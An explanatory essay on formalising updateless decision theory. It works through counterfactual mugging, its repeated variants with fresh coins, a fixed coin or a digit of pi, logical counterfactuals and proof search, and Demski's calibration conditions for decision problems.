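# Formalising updateless decision theory for repeated decisions

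## What updateless decision theory says and what a formal version must specify

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given how likely it thinks various states of the world are and how much it values the possible results. In most versions, an agent that learns something revises its probabilities, then picks the action that looks best under the revised ones. These theories are called "updateful". Updateless decision theory (UDT) drops the revision step. It evaluates policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do after every possible history of observations. An updateless agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, the probabilities it held before it observed anything, and follows that policy whatever it then observes.

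The computer engineer Wei Dai set out the idea on the discussion forum LessWrong in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), though the name came later. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, as co-inventor. The philosopher David Gauthier had already argued for choosing whole policies in 1994.

### One counterfactual mugging

The standard test case comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), which was posted about five months before Dai's post. Joshua Von Korff had devised much the same problem by 2007, according to a comment that *Timeline of decision theory* attributes to Carl Shulman. In the problem, Omega, an honest and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay the $100 after tails.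 The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After the toss, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. Nesov rules out the obvious ways around this conflict. The agent cannot have signed a binding contract beforehand, because it did not know that the game existed, and it cannot hope to recover the money in a later round, because the game is played only once.

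A causal decision theory agent counts only what its act brings about, while an evidential decision theory agent counts whatever its act is evidence for. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* records that both refuse to pay, since after tails paying would neither bring about the $10,000 nor be evidence of getting it. Both would have seen the value of agreeing to the deal if offered it before the toss, but only the updateless agent pays after tails. Reference works disagree about timeless decision theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky's forerunner of UDT. LessWrong Wiki says its answer "seems undefined", while Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* says the agent refuses, because it asks what it would have committed to given everything it has observed so far. This disagreement over a one-off problem with two options shows how loosely people first stated these theories.

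People still disagree about whether paying is rational. A commenter under Nesov's post objected that the coin has already landed on the losing side and that nothing the agent does now makes the $10,000 any likelier. The LessWrong user AlephNeil offered one answer in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010). If an automaton that functions exactly like the agent is no different in principle from the agent, then the agent also makes its choice inside Omega's prediction. It cannot tell whether it is deciding for real after tails or inside the prediction after heads, and it has to make the same decision in both cases. A symmetric variant also counts against refusing. In this version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid on the other side. An agent that pays gains $9,900 for certain, while one that refuses gets nothing.

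The verdict depends on the prior, though. Another commenter imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying earns $4,950 × (1 − p) on average and a policy of refusing earns $10,000 × p, so refusing is better once p exceeds about 0.33. Defenders of paying reply that a sensible prior gives Omega far more weight than No-mega. They may well be right, but UDT itself doesn't specify which prior to have.

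### A finite model

Fallenstein (2014), in *SUDT*, wrote the theory down in a form small enough to check by hand. (The initials stand for Simple Updateless Decision Theory.) A decision problem consists of:

- a set of possible worlds, with a prior probability P(ω) for each world ω;
- a set of situations in which the agent may have to decide, where a situation s includes everything the agent then perceives and remembers;
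- for each situation s, a set A(s) of available actions;
- a set of outcomes, and an outcome function o(ω, π) that gives the result of following policy π in world ω;
- a utility function u, which attaches a number to each outcome.

A policy π assigns to every situation s one action π(s) from A(s). The agent chooses the policy that maximises

EU(π) = Σ P(ω) · u(o(ω, π)), summed over all worlds ω.

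In Nesov's problem there are two worlds with probability 1/2 each, one situation (Omega asks for the money) and two policies.

| Policy | Heads world | Tails world | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An updateful agent can use the same table, but it replaces P(ω) with P(ω | s). Once Omega has asked, tails has probability 1, so the agent ignores the heads column and compares −100 with 0. This calculation requires a record of which situations occur in which worlds, which Fallenstein's formalism lacks. The formalism therefore doesn't represent the fact that Omega never asks after heads, which makes the case for refusing hard to see.

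The two calculations can give different answers even when the evidence rules out no world. Fallenstein takes an example from the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh. A coin lands heads with probability 1/1000. After heads, each of a million people in separate rooms must choose H or T, and things go well only if all of them choose H. After tails, the organiser asks one person picked at random, and things go well if that person chooses T. For anyone who is asked, heads is now about a thousand times as likely as tails, which seems to favour H. But if everyone follows the policy of choosing H, the prior probability of the good outcome is only 1/1000. If k people (at least one) would choose T, that probability is 999/1000 × k/1,000,000, which reaches its maximum of 0.999 when all million would choose T.

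Commenters raised two concerns about the model. First, if an agent is so selfish that it does not care about worlds it knows it is not in, refusing Omega is right even under the updateless formula, because the agent gives no weight to the +10,000 in the heads column. Fallenstein accepted this, reasoning that an agent's values are part of the problem statement and that a decision theory need not correct them. Second, each world in the model settles every chance event before the agent acts, but Omega might toss a coin because of something the agent did. Each world could specify in advance how every conceivable toss would fall, but this would require a much longer list of worlds, and repeated decisions would make it longer still.

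### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

Dai's original version, which Dai later labelled UDT1, maximises over something smaller than a policy. Dai pictures the agent as a program S that receives an input X, holding all its memories and sense data, and must return an output Y. The world is a program too, or a list of candidate programs, and some of these run S or something logically equivalent to it. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule exactly. On input X, the agent returns the output Y that maximises

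EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over all joint histories E of the world programs.

Here U(E) is the utility of a history E, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent answered X with Y. Dai calls M the "mathematical intuition". The agent uses X only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, not as evidence about which program is real. It then weighs the effects of that output in every program, including those in which X never occurs.

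Dai wrote the counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code, with heads as the losing side and a starting balance of $100. With a perfect predictor, the output "give $100" leads to an expected balance of $5,050, which is $4,950 more than the $100 from refusing. The code calls a function for Omega's prediction that Dai leaves unwritten. The agent has to use its mathematical intuition to analyse that function and infer that its result tends to match the agent's own output.

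In February 2010 Dai published a repair, UDT1.1. Before using its input X, the agent evaluates whole mappings f from inputs to outputs by EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E) and finds the best one, f*. It then looks up f*(X). McAllister remarks that finding f* uses no input, so an agent with a memory needs to do it only once. Fallenstein's maximisation has this form.

A coordination problem prompted the repair. Two copies of one agent receive the inputs 1 and 2, and they win a prize only if their outputs, A or B, differ. A UDT1 agent that has received 1 compares answering A with answering B, but the problem is symmetric between them, so it has no reason to choose either. A UDT1.1 agent compares the four possible mappings from inputs to outputs, sees that two of them win, and picks one using a fixed tie-breaking rule. Its copy picks the same one. A UDT1 agent would also succeed if its mathematical intuition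 happened to contain the right expectations about the other copy, but then the solution would depend entirely on a component that nobody had specified. The two versions agree in the single mugging, which has only one situation. From here on, "UDT" without a number means UDT1.1.

To be updateless, a theory must choose policies instead of actions and also stop conditioning on observations. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates these two changes with formulas. In the evidential case, an updateful agent maximises E[U | D, Obs], the expected utility given its decision D and its observations. An updateless agent maximises E[U | D̃], the expected utility given only its decision rule D̃. An agent that chooses a rule but still conditions on having seen tails calculates an expected utility of −100 for the rule "pay",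 so it refuses as before.

### What the maximisation takes as given

The prior, the list of policies and the map from policies to outcomes must all be specified before the maximisation. The list depends on which actions and observations are possible, but *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets aside how an agent should identify its possible actions and what counts as an observation. In McAllister's notation, the function M contains both the prior and the map, and Dai assumed that the agent has such a function.

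The map in the table above comes directly from the story, which stipulates that a payer receives $10,000 after heads. Deriving the map is harder for an agent that must work from a description of the world that includes the agent itself. Suppose the agent is a known deterministic computation A(), and A() in fact refuses to pay. To derive the map, the agent must still determine what would have happened if A() had paid.

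The natural move is to condition on paying:

P(outcome | A() = pay) = P(outcome and A() = pay) / P(A() = pay).

A sufficiently accurate description of the world assigns probability zero to A() = pay, so the right-hand side is 0/0, which is undefined. Adding a little uncertainty about the action avoids this, but the answer may be bad. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost sure to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck its hardware. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent has probably been damaged and should pay a good deal to be reset. The best action therefore looks worse than it is, because it is correlated with damage it does not cause.

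Causal decision theory avoids division by zero by setting the agent's physical action directly in the model and holding fixed everything that action does not cause. This goes wrong when another part of the world runs the same computation as the agent. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs, suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0. If the other program cooperates with a fixed probability p, cooperating gets 2p on average and defecting gets 2p + 1, so the causal agent defects. Its twin does the same, and each gets 1. The mistake is to hold p fixed while varying the agent's action, because the two programs' outputs cannot differ.

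UDT needs a different supposition: that the algorithm itself had another output everywhere it runs, including in Omega's prediction. A statement about what would follow from this is a logical counterfactual. Since a fixed computation could not have had another output, the supposition is a contradiction, and a formal version of UDT must explain how to reason from it without making every statement derivable. People can reason this way informally. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein point out that one can sensibly describe how Internet cryptography would collapse if P equalled NP (roughly, if every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), and that the description would still seem sound after a proof that P does not equal NP.

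Researchers have examined two ways of making updateless decision theory precise. The first is to draw a graph with a node for the agent's algorithm, change that node and trace the effects. Nobody has a general method for building the graph. Such a method would have to identify the same algorithm when it is written in another programming language, and represent an opponent who copies the agent 80 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

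The second replaces the graph with a search for proofs. Let E() be a program that computes the outcome. The procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome o, tries every policy. It returns the first policy π for which Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves "if A() = π then E() = o". In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it finds no proof that any policy yields 3, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates. The search can wrongly rank the choices of a program that always returns Low, in a world where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic proves that this program does not return Med. Anything follows from a false premise, so "if it returns Med, the outcome is 3" is a theorem, and a search that tries Med before High will report Med as the best choice.

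Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed that the error does not arise when the program under study is the search procedure itself, which then gets the best outcome it can prove attainable. This result covers an important case, but it does not help when outcomes depend on chance. The agent must then weigh probabilities given A() = π, which brings back the problem of conditioning on an event with probability zero.

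This gap was still open in 2023, when MacDermott and colleagues wrote that UDT "and FDT are not formally defined" (FDT is functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT). They suggest that conditioning on the agent's decision rule is probably an adequate substitute, since one can estimate the necessary probabilities by watching similar agents. This seems workable for an agent unsure of its own rule, but an agent that knows its rule gives every other rule probability zero, so conditioning on any of those again gives 0/0.

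### A mugging on a digit of pi

*(Correction: the sentence just before this heading contains a garbled phrase. It should read: "For an agent unsure of its own rule this looks workable, but an agent that knows its rule is back at 0/0.")*

In a postscript to the original problem, Nesov asks the reader to assume that the coin is deterministic, so that it lands tails in practically all of reality and Omega never considers paying. The counterlogical mugging goes further by replacing the coin with an unknown mathematical fact. Omega asks for $100 because some remote digit of pi is odd, and says that if the digit had been even, it would have paid $10,000 to anyone who would pay the $100 when the digit is odd.

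An agent that could not compute the digit beforehand might have assigned probability 1/2 to each parity, and the sum is again $4,950. But arithmetic is false in the "even" world, so a prior that includes it must assign probability to impossible worlds, and the outcome function must describe what Omega does in them. It is also unclear which prior counts as the one held before any observation, since an agent with more computing time would have known the digit from the start. Dai listed reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem in 2009. Later work on logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to unproved statements and improve them over time, provides part of the solution.

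### Pseudo-formal proposals and four tests

A proposal is pseudo-formal if its author states it partly in mathematics but leaves some terms undefined, or does not show that anything can satisfy its conditions. UDT1 is a clear example because its formula is exact but M is undefined. Fallenstein's model is fully formal, but only because the user supplies the outcome function by hand. Four tests help to judge the more ambitious proposals.

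1. The account defines its terms. A symbol for "what would happen if the agent chose π" does not pass until somebody says how to compute it, or at least what would make an answer correct.

2. It gives a verdict in every repeated case. Handling one mugging is not enough if the account falls silent when Omega comes back. A default does not count either: when the proof search finds nothing, it returns whichever policy comes first in alphabetical order.

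3. Its conditions can hold together. In one version of Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone. An agent that takes the box alone only when it is empty falsifies every prediction, so no such predictor can exist. MacDermott and colleagues restore consistency by making the prediction depend on the agent's rule: the predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing the box full.

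4. It does not advise its own replacement. Causal decision theory fails here. Soares and Fallenstein consider a causal agent that is about to face its own copy in the prisoner's dilemma. Before the copying, it calculates that rewriting itself to cooperate will earn 2 instead of 1, so it abandons causal decision theory. After the copying, it regards its twin's choice as independent and sees no reason to change. The successor it would design is also flawed, since it does well only in problems that begin after the rewrite. A blackmailer who obtained the original code earlier can still exploit it.

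## Repeated counterfactual muggings worked through

In Nesov's problem, Omega plays only once. If Omega repeats the game, a lot depends on whether it tosses a new coin each time, reuses the first toss or uses a mathematical fact instead. In each case, we assume that the stakes stay at $100 against $10,000 and that Omega's predictions are always right.

### A fresh coin every round

Each week Omega tosses a new fair coin and runs the mugging again, looking only at whether the agent would have paid that week. Always paying is worth $4,950 a round, as in the single mugging, or $495,000 over 100 rounds.

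If k of the 100 flips land heads, the payer's total in dollars is

10,000k − 100(100 − k) = 10,100k − 10,000.

Over 100 rounds, one head and 99 tails leave the payer $100 ahead. The payer therefore ends behind only if every flip lands tails, which loses $10,000 and has a probability of 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. After ten rounds, the chance of being behind is already only 1 in 1,024. An agent that always refuses neither gains nor loses money, however the coins land.

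A causal agent that updates on each toss still refuses every time. Omega works from the agent's policy and ignores its past conduct, so paying $100 this week does not earn the agent $10,000 next week. (If Omega did go by past conduct, each payment would build a reputation for paying, and even this agent would have an ordinary reason to pay.) But anyone who compared the long-run earnings of payers and refusers would soon see that payers earn more. In a footnote to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Abram Demski says he thinks a good account of learning should guarantee that an agent facing independent coins eventually learns to pay.

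### One coin, for ever

The essay opens with a less comfortable case, single-coin repetition. Omega explains that the coin landed tails and collects its $100. A week later it returns and asks for another $100 based on the same flip. In the third week it says it will keep coming forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated what the agent does after tails and paid $10,000 for every week in which the simulated agent paid.

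Demski assumes that every dollar is worth the same to the agent, and discounts later weeks so that the infinite total is well defined. Let γ be the weekly discount factor, and let d(t) be 1 if the policy pays in week t and 0 if it refuses, with the first offer in week 0. Then

EU = ½ Σ γ^t · 10,000 · d(t) − ½ Σ γ^t · 100 · d(t) = 4,950 · Σ γ^t · d(t).

With γ = 0.99, the weights γ^t add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so always paying has an expected value of $495,000 under the prior. This is the average of a discounted gain of $1,000,000 after heads and a discounted loss of $10,000 after tails.

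The formula is linear in the payments, so a payment in one week does not change the value of a payment in another. Each payment adds a positive term, so skipping any week lowers the total. If Omega's prize were below $100, every term would be negative and the best policy would be never to pay. A UDT agent therefore pays always or never, unless the prize is exactly $100, in which case all policies tie. Otherwise, policies in between, such as paying for a year and then stopping (worth about $201,000), have values in between. The result depends on the assumption about money. In Demski's five-round bargaining example with limited wealth, the agent pays twice and then stops.

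The prior value and the range of possible results are the same as for 100 fresh coins without discounting:

| Always paying | Fresh coins, 100 rounds | One coin for ever, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $495,000 | $495,000 |
| Best result | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |
| Chance of the best result | 2^−100 | 1/2 |
| Worst result | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Chance of the worst result | 2^−100 | 1/2 |

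An agent that maximises expected dollars is indifferent between the two columns. Most people would not be, partly because of risk and probably also because of who gets the money. *Two Types of Updatelessness* (a short forum post) distinguishes what it calls "mixed-upside" problems from problems in which updateless choice benefits the agent making the choice.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* classes counterfactual mugging as mixed-upside because the gains go to possible selves that the deciding agent no longer believes in. If a new coin is tossed each week, an agent that pays after tails almost certainly collects after heads in some other week. If one coin is used throughout and has landed tails, the agent would have collected only in a course of events that it knows did not happen.

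By the hundredth week the agent has handed over $10,000, and Demski expects many readers to feel that it is being foolish. One commenter, however, was happy to go on paying for another fifty years, which with weekly offers means $260,000 against $26 million. The calculation is the same every week, so anyone who wants the agent to stop has to reject the prior, the linear utility or the rule of maximising over policies.

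### The same digit of pi every week

For readers who would still pay, Demski replaces the coin with a digit in the binary expansion of pi and has Omega use the same digit every week. If the prior gives each value probability 1/2, the calculation is the same as before and a UDT agent pays forever. The agent may refuse to pay if the prior reflects some knowledge of the digit.

Let p be the prior probability that the digit has the value on which Omega pays out. Paying is then worth

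10,000p − 100(1 − p) = 10,100p − 100

dollars a week, which is positive when p is above 1/101. An agent whose prior leaves the digit at 1/2 pays, while an agent whose prior already contains the unfavourable digit refuses. Both are following UDT.

Partial knowledge makes the choice of prior harder. In the discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, the post's author says there is no apparent line between being too updateless and not being updateless enough, and asks how many rules of thumb about prime numbers an agent should use if the mugging depends on whether a large number is prime. Suppose Omega pays $10,000 if a random-looking 100-digit number is prime, but only to someone who would pay $100 if it is composite. About 1 in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so an agent that knows only this refuses, because paying has an expected loss of about $56. If the agent also knows that the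 number is odd, the chance doubles and the expected loss falls to about $12. If it also knows that the number is not divisible by 3, the chance rises to about 1 in 77, and paying has an expected gain of about $32. If a full test then shows that the number is composite, refusing is best again. Any of these states of knowledge could serve as the prior, and UDT does not specify which to use. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski still counts the choice of which mathematical truths to include in the prior as one of the main philosophical questions for supporters of UDT.

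*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an agent that can compute the millionth digit of pi once Omega has made its offer, but must choose its decision algorithm beforehand. At that point the digit looks like a coin toss, so the designer wants an algorithm that will pay even after it has proved what the digit is. Once the digit is proved, however, Omega seems to be demanding money because of a fact as certain as 2 + 2 = 4.

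One commenter on the post replied that the problem is not well defined. If the digit is odd, a correct check would show that it is odd, so there is no fact about what the agent would do after verifying that it is even. Another suggested splitting the agent's program into a part that computes the digit and a part that decides whether to pay, so that Omega can examine the second separately. A third idea was for Omega to treat the agent as a payer if "the digit is even, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so the agent does not pay". This works only when the digit is harder to settle than the agent's behaviour. If there is a short proof that the digit is odd, both statements have short proofs, since anything follows from a false premise.

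It also matters how Omega chose the digit. An Omega that knows pi can pick only digits on which the agent loses, and collect $100 each time from any agent that gives even odds to every digit it hasn't computed. A commenter under the same post proposed that Omega first toss a coin to decide whether odd or even is the losing side. If the agent can verify the toss, Omega can't exploit it this way, and the commenter would then keep paying however obvious the digit became. A comment on *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* similarly puts the prior on the process by which Omega selected its mathematical fact. These proposals give the agent an ordinary physical uncertainty to be updateless about. They don't help if Omega was bound to use the millionth digit and the agent is uncertain only about the mathematics.

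Could the agent at least recognise which digits are hard enough to treat as coins? A commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* tested this with a model based on proof search:

1. The agent looks only at short proofs. The predictor looks at medium-length proofs, which are enough to simulate the agent, and only a long proof settles the digit.
2. For each action, the agent looks for a short proof of what it would earn under each value of the digit. It adds the two amounts and takes the action with the highest sum.
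3. It can prove that paying earns −100 under one value and 10,000 under the other, a sum of 9,900.
4. To prove that refusing does better, it would need the predictor to reward a refuser. The predictor would have to prove that the agent pays if the digit is unfavourable. But it can also prove that the agent refuses, and together the two proofs would settle the digit at medium length, which the first step rules out.

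So the agent pays, but only because it cannot work out what refusing would earn. It cannot rule out an easy proof of the digit, in which case the predictor might reward every agent. An agent too weak to find the digit also cannot prove that the digit is hard to find. Another participant replied that experience or cryptographic assumptions could make the agent confident that the digit is hard to find, and the commenter accepted that this might work.

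Another stopping rule is possible when the offers are weekly. Someone who would have worked out the digit by day 1,000 would refuse a first offer on day 1,001, so perhaps an agent that has been paying should also stop that day. The commenter who raised this noted that Omega's having already announced the digit complicates the argument. Another commenter pointed out that if the digit had been different, the agent's calculation would have given a different result too.

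### Whether repetition adds anything

Some readers of Demski's essay doubted that the single-coin case is a repeated problem. One compared it to a single visit in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Another asked why Demski didn't just raise the stakes, since the agent learns nothing relevant between rounds. The arithmetic supports them, because a one-off mugging for $10,000 against a prize of $1,000,000 has the same prior value and the same two results as the repeated version. Demski conceded in the comments that the example persuades mainly people who already share the intuition, and in *Geometric UDT* (2025) he called the essay "mostly motivation".

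Demski replies that repetition matters because it is how an agent learns which problem it faces. In a thought experiment the agent is given the right probabilities, but a real agent must have learned that Omega is honest, that it predicts well and that its coin is fair. People who describe Newcomb's problem often add that Omega has played the game many times without a mistake. Demski considers this detail important because a track record is evidence about the problem. He would call a coin fair if its flip fits naturally into a sequence that seems to settle near 50-50 and has no other pattern the agent could exploit. In *Coherent Care* he argues more generally that classical decision problems require the agent to understand its situation, while in versions with learning the question is whether and when it could come to understand it.

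This reply works much better for fresh coins than for the case that prompted it. An agent that pays in the fresh-coin game will probably receive $10,000 within the first few weeks, and can check the coin's frequencies as it goes. In the single-coin game, an agent whose coin lands tails sees only that flip and never sees Omega pay anyone. Its hundredth visit from Omega looks the same whether Omega is honest or a swindler who always claims tails. The agent's grounds for believing in the prize must come from elsewhere, such as Omega's games with other people.

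In a separate exchange about the original mugging, Demski went further and argued that an agent in a truly one-off situation "can do anything at all", including refuse, because it has had no chance to learn which behaviour is better. He accepted that a learning agent might refuse a finite number of muggings, as mistakes on the way to a better policy, but not that it might refuse for ever. His opponent answered that an agent can learn about a problem it has never faced, by watching others or from trustworthy testimony, and that we can then ask what it should do the first time it faces the problem. Demski agreed that such learning is possible, but expected it to work by generalising from similar situations, much as learning from repetition does. That may be how the agent gets its information, but it doesn't settle what a well-informed agent should do the first time Omega asks.

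Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) extends the idea to problems that nobody has faced before. An agent forecasts what will happen by examining similar problems that are small enough to work through, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. A chess player who imagines a bishop move, sees that it loses and decides against it has learned from a game that never took place. In this sense even a single prisoner's dilemma is repeated, and players can cooperate by copying what the other did in the simpler versions. Demski presents logical time as an informal aid to intuition and says he is not interested in attempts to define it formally. Treating a game as repeated also raises a difficulty, because under the folk theorem of game theory, roughly, almost any outcome of a repeated game can be stable, including near-constant defection. An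 agent that knows its game is repeated therefore still needs a further principle for choosing what to do.

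## The view that a fixed prior is enough

Under classic UDT, an agent follows in every round the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior. No other policy does better under that prior, but this is true by definition, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that probabilities from before the game should govern a choice made during it. The more persuasive arguments concern what an updating agent would want for itself and how well different agents do on average.

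### Why an updating agent would tie its own hands

Suppose an updating agent learns of the counterfactual mugging before the coin toss. It foresees that it will refuse to pay after tails, so it values the game at zero. A device that forced it to pay would raise that value to $4,950, so the agent should be willing to spend any smaller amount on it. In the single-coin repetition with a weekly discount factor of 0.99, the device is worth up to $495,000. A UDT agent doesn't need the device because it would pay without being forced.

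Threats create the same need for commitment. An agent may want to deter others from breaking a contract by promising to retaliate, even at a loss to itself. Once somebody has broken the contract, retaliating only adds to the agent's loss, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend against it, and a partner who foresees this isn't deterred. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) informally describe UDT as taking the action one would have wanted to commit to, had one considered the situation in advance. An agent that already does this should not need commitments.

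A fixed prior doesn't make the agent ignore evidence, since a policy can prescribe different actions after different observations. Let φ stand for what the agent chooses, and let o range over a set of observations of which exactly one will occur. Then

E(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) · E(u | φ, o), summed over all observations o.

Suppose the agent reconsiders only its response to one observation, o₁. If the change affects neither the probability of any observation nor the expected utility after the others, only the o₁ term in the expected-utility sum changes. The agent then maximises the sum by maximising E(u | φ, o₁), as an updating agent does. The two agents choose differently when there is cross-branch entanglement, meaning that the payoff in one possible course of events depends on what the agent would do in another. Most everyday choices involve little or no such entanglement.

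In a variant of the mugging, the agent uses evidence in one case and disregards it in another. Omega has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and makes some practice tosses before the one that counts. Suppose that after heads Omega asks what the agent would have done after tails given the same practice tosses. With our stakes, the best policy is then to pay unless the estimated chance of tails exceeds 100/101. If all n practice tosses land tails, this chance is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the agent starts refusing after 100 tails in a row.

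Now suppose that Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, and pays with a probability equal to the overall chance that the agent would hand over the $100. Paying after practice results e then adds

p(e) · (5,000 − 100 · P(tails | e))

to the expected value. This is positive for every e, so the agent pays even after a thousand tails. Demski and his co-authors conclude that UDT takes account of a piece of information when Omega's own counterfactual reasoning does. That seems a sensible way to treat evidence, provided the agent knows how Omega reasons.

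The argument from binding gives an agent a reason to bind itself before the toss, while the $10,000 is still possible. But the device would be worthless to an agent that never bound itself and has now seen tails, so the argument gives that agent no reason to use it. A defender of UDT still has to explain why this agent should act as though it had made the commitment.

### Decision problems as tests of procedures

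Demski's *Coherent Care* tries to close the gap by asking what it means to put an agent into a decision problem. Many decision theorists think of themselves as giving advice to someone who has certain beliefs and faces certain options. Demski calls this pair a decision-point: a subjective state S (the agent's probabilities and utilities, with causal information if the theory needs it) and a set A of available actions. He thinks a designer's view is more useful. The designer chooses a decision procedure f, which is a function from decision-points to actions:

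f(S, A) = a, with a in A.

A decision problem D is then a function, possibly involving chance, that takes a whole procedure and returns a world and a utility:

D(f) = (w, u).

The problem may call f on one or several decision-points to compute its result. It has no access to f's source code, so the result can depend only on what f would do. A good procedure earns high expected utility on a wide range of problems.

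In Transparent Newcomb, the earlier problem, Omega puts $1,000,000 in a large transparent box if and only if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. A small box beside it always contains money, say $1,000. To run this problem, Omega calls f on the decision-point "the large box is full", fills the box or leaves it empty according to the answer, and then calls f again on what the agent really sees. The agent gets $1,000,000 if f's answer to the first call is to leave the small box, but if the answer is to take both, the agent finds the large box empty and gets $1,000.

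Only what the agent does when the large box is full affects the result here. Demski sometimes says that the agent should leave the small box even when the large one is empty, but that is right only if Omega also checks that case.

Some decision problems are inconsistent with some decision procedures. In the Smoking Lesion, a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, which are otherwise unrelated. The agent would enjoy smoking whether or not it has the lesion. Suppose 20 per cent of people have the lesion, and 80 per cent of them smoke, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Half of smokers then have the lesion, but only about 6 per cent of non-smokers do. Causal decision theory recommends smoking. If everyone covered by these statistics followed it, however, everyone would smoke, and only 20 per cent of smokers would have the lesion. An agent that knows it follows causal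 decision theory must therefore disbelieve the statistics or conclude that they don't apply to it.

Transparent Newcomb seems to have the same defect, since an agent that takes both boxes can never find the large one full. This puzzled Demski, because the problem seemed well defined to him. The advice-giver's notion can't distinguish the two cases, because the beliefs at each decision-point are coherent. Demski proposes two conditions that compare those beliefs with what happens when the procedure runs.

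Observation calibration treats the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which the world moves between hidden states and the agent sees only part of them. The model is memoryless, so each call to f comes with a single observation event o. The problem is calibrated for f if, at every call, the subjective probabilities equal the true ones:

S(e) = P(e | o) for every event e, where P is the distribution over worlds that f produces.

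The utility estimates must match in the same way. The condition doesn't apply when P(o) = 0, and this exemption admits Transparent Newcomb. If f takes both boxes, Omega still calls f on "the large box is full", but that observation never occurs, so there is no true conditional probability that the agent's belief has to match.

Subjective-state calibration drops the exemption. Here the agent observes an entire subjective state S, and the condition compares S with the runs in which S appears, including any run in which it appears only inside Omega's calculation:

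S(e) = P(e | S occurs somewhere in the run).

A procedure that takes both boxes violates this. When Omega calls it, the subjective state assigns probability 1 to the large box being full, but the box is empty in every such run.

| Problem and procedure | Observation-calibrated | Subjective-state-calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb, leaves the small box | Yes | Yes |
| Transparent Newcomb, takes both | Yes | No |
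| Smoking Lesion, causal agent | No | No |

Omega can restore subjective-state calibration by using a more cautious state in its prediction, one in which the agent sees what appears to be a full box and knows that it may be imaginary. The agent can then update and still make the right choice, because it allows for the possibility that its choice determines what goes into the box. AlephNeil's reply about the counterfactual mugging used the same idea. This approach requires a rule for how an agent should divide its belief between being real and being imagined, and theories of anthropic reasoning disagree about that rule. Demski counts this against the definition. The definition also makes irrelevant facts matter, since Omega can change a problem by imagining the agent in some situation and then ignoring the answer.

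Neither condition is free of trouble. If f never takes some action, a calibrated agent gives that action probability zero, and evidential decision theory can't evaluate it, for the reason given earlier about dividing zero by zero. Demski considers three remedies:

- The agent could simply never choose an action of probability zero. A problem could then push it into any action at all by giving the others probability zero, which he regards as a real defect.
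- The agent could take every action with some tiny probability. He likes this option, since an agent that learns from experience also needs to try things.
- The condition could exempt beliefs about the agent's own actions and require only that probabilities conditional on those actions be right.

David Lewis, who defended causal decision theory, rejected this kind of requirement altogether in his reply to the "tickle defence". This defence holds that a lesion can influence a rational agent's choice only through a desire the agent can notice. Once the agent has taken that desire into account, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion, so even an evidential agent may smoke. Lewis argued that decision theory should also guide people who lack such self-knowledge.

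Demski answers that designers don't put flaws into their designs on purpose, and that it is unfair to misdescribe a problem to an agent and then blame it for choosing badly. Lewis has a point about people, who often misjudge their own motives. Demski himself accepts that calibration is unrealistic, because agents can be deeply mistaken and Bayesian updating doesn't always correct them. He would give up calibration only in exchange for guarantees about learning.

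### An optimal procedure for each problem

For any observation-calibrated problem, UDT selects an optimal procedure. The problem determines a probability distribution over worlds for each procedure, and an agent that uses these probabilities as its prior will choose the policy with the highest average utility. This agent leaves the small box in Transparent Newcomb and pays in the counterfactual mugging. Procedures that pay do better on average, which gives anyone willing to judge procedures by their average results the missing reason to pay after tails.

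The argument for preferring observation calibration, and with it UDT, is that it is more general. A technique called superconditioning represents almost any change of belief as ordinary Bayesian updating in a larger space of possibilities, and it turns essentially every subjective-state-calibrated problem into an observation-calibrated one. The reverse translation seems to require restrictions on what predictors may do. But Demski isn't sure of this, and says he could come to think the two conditions are equally expressive. If they are, generality is not a reason to prefer UDT.

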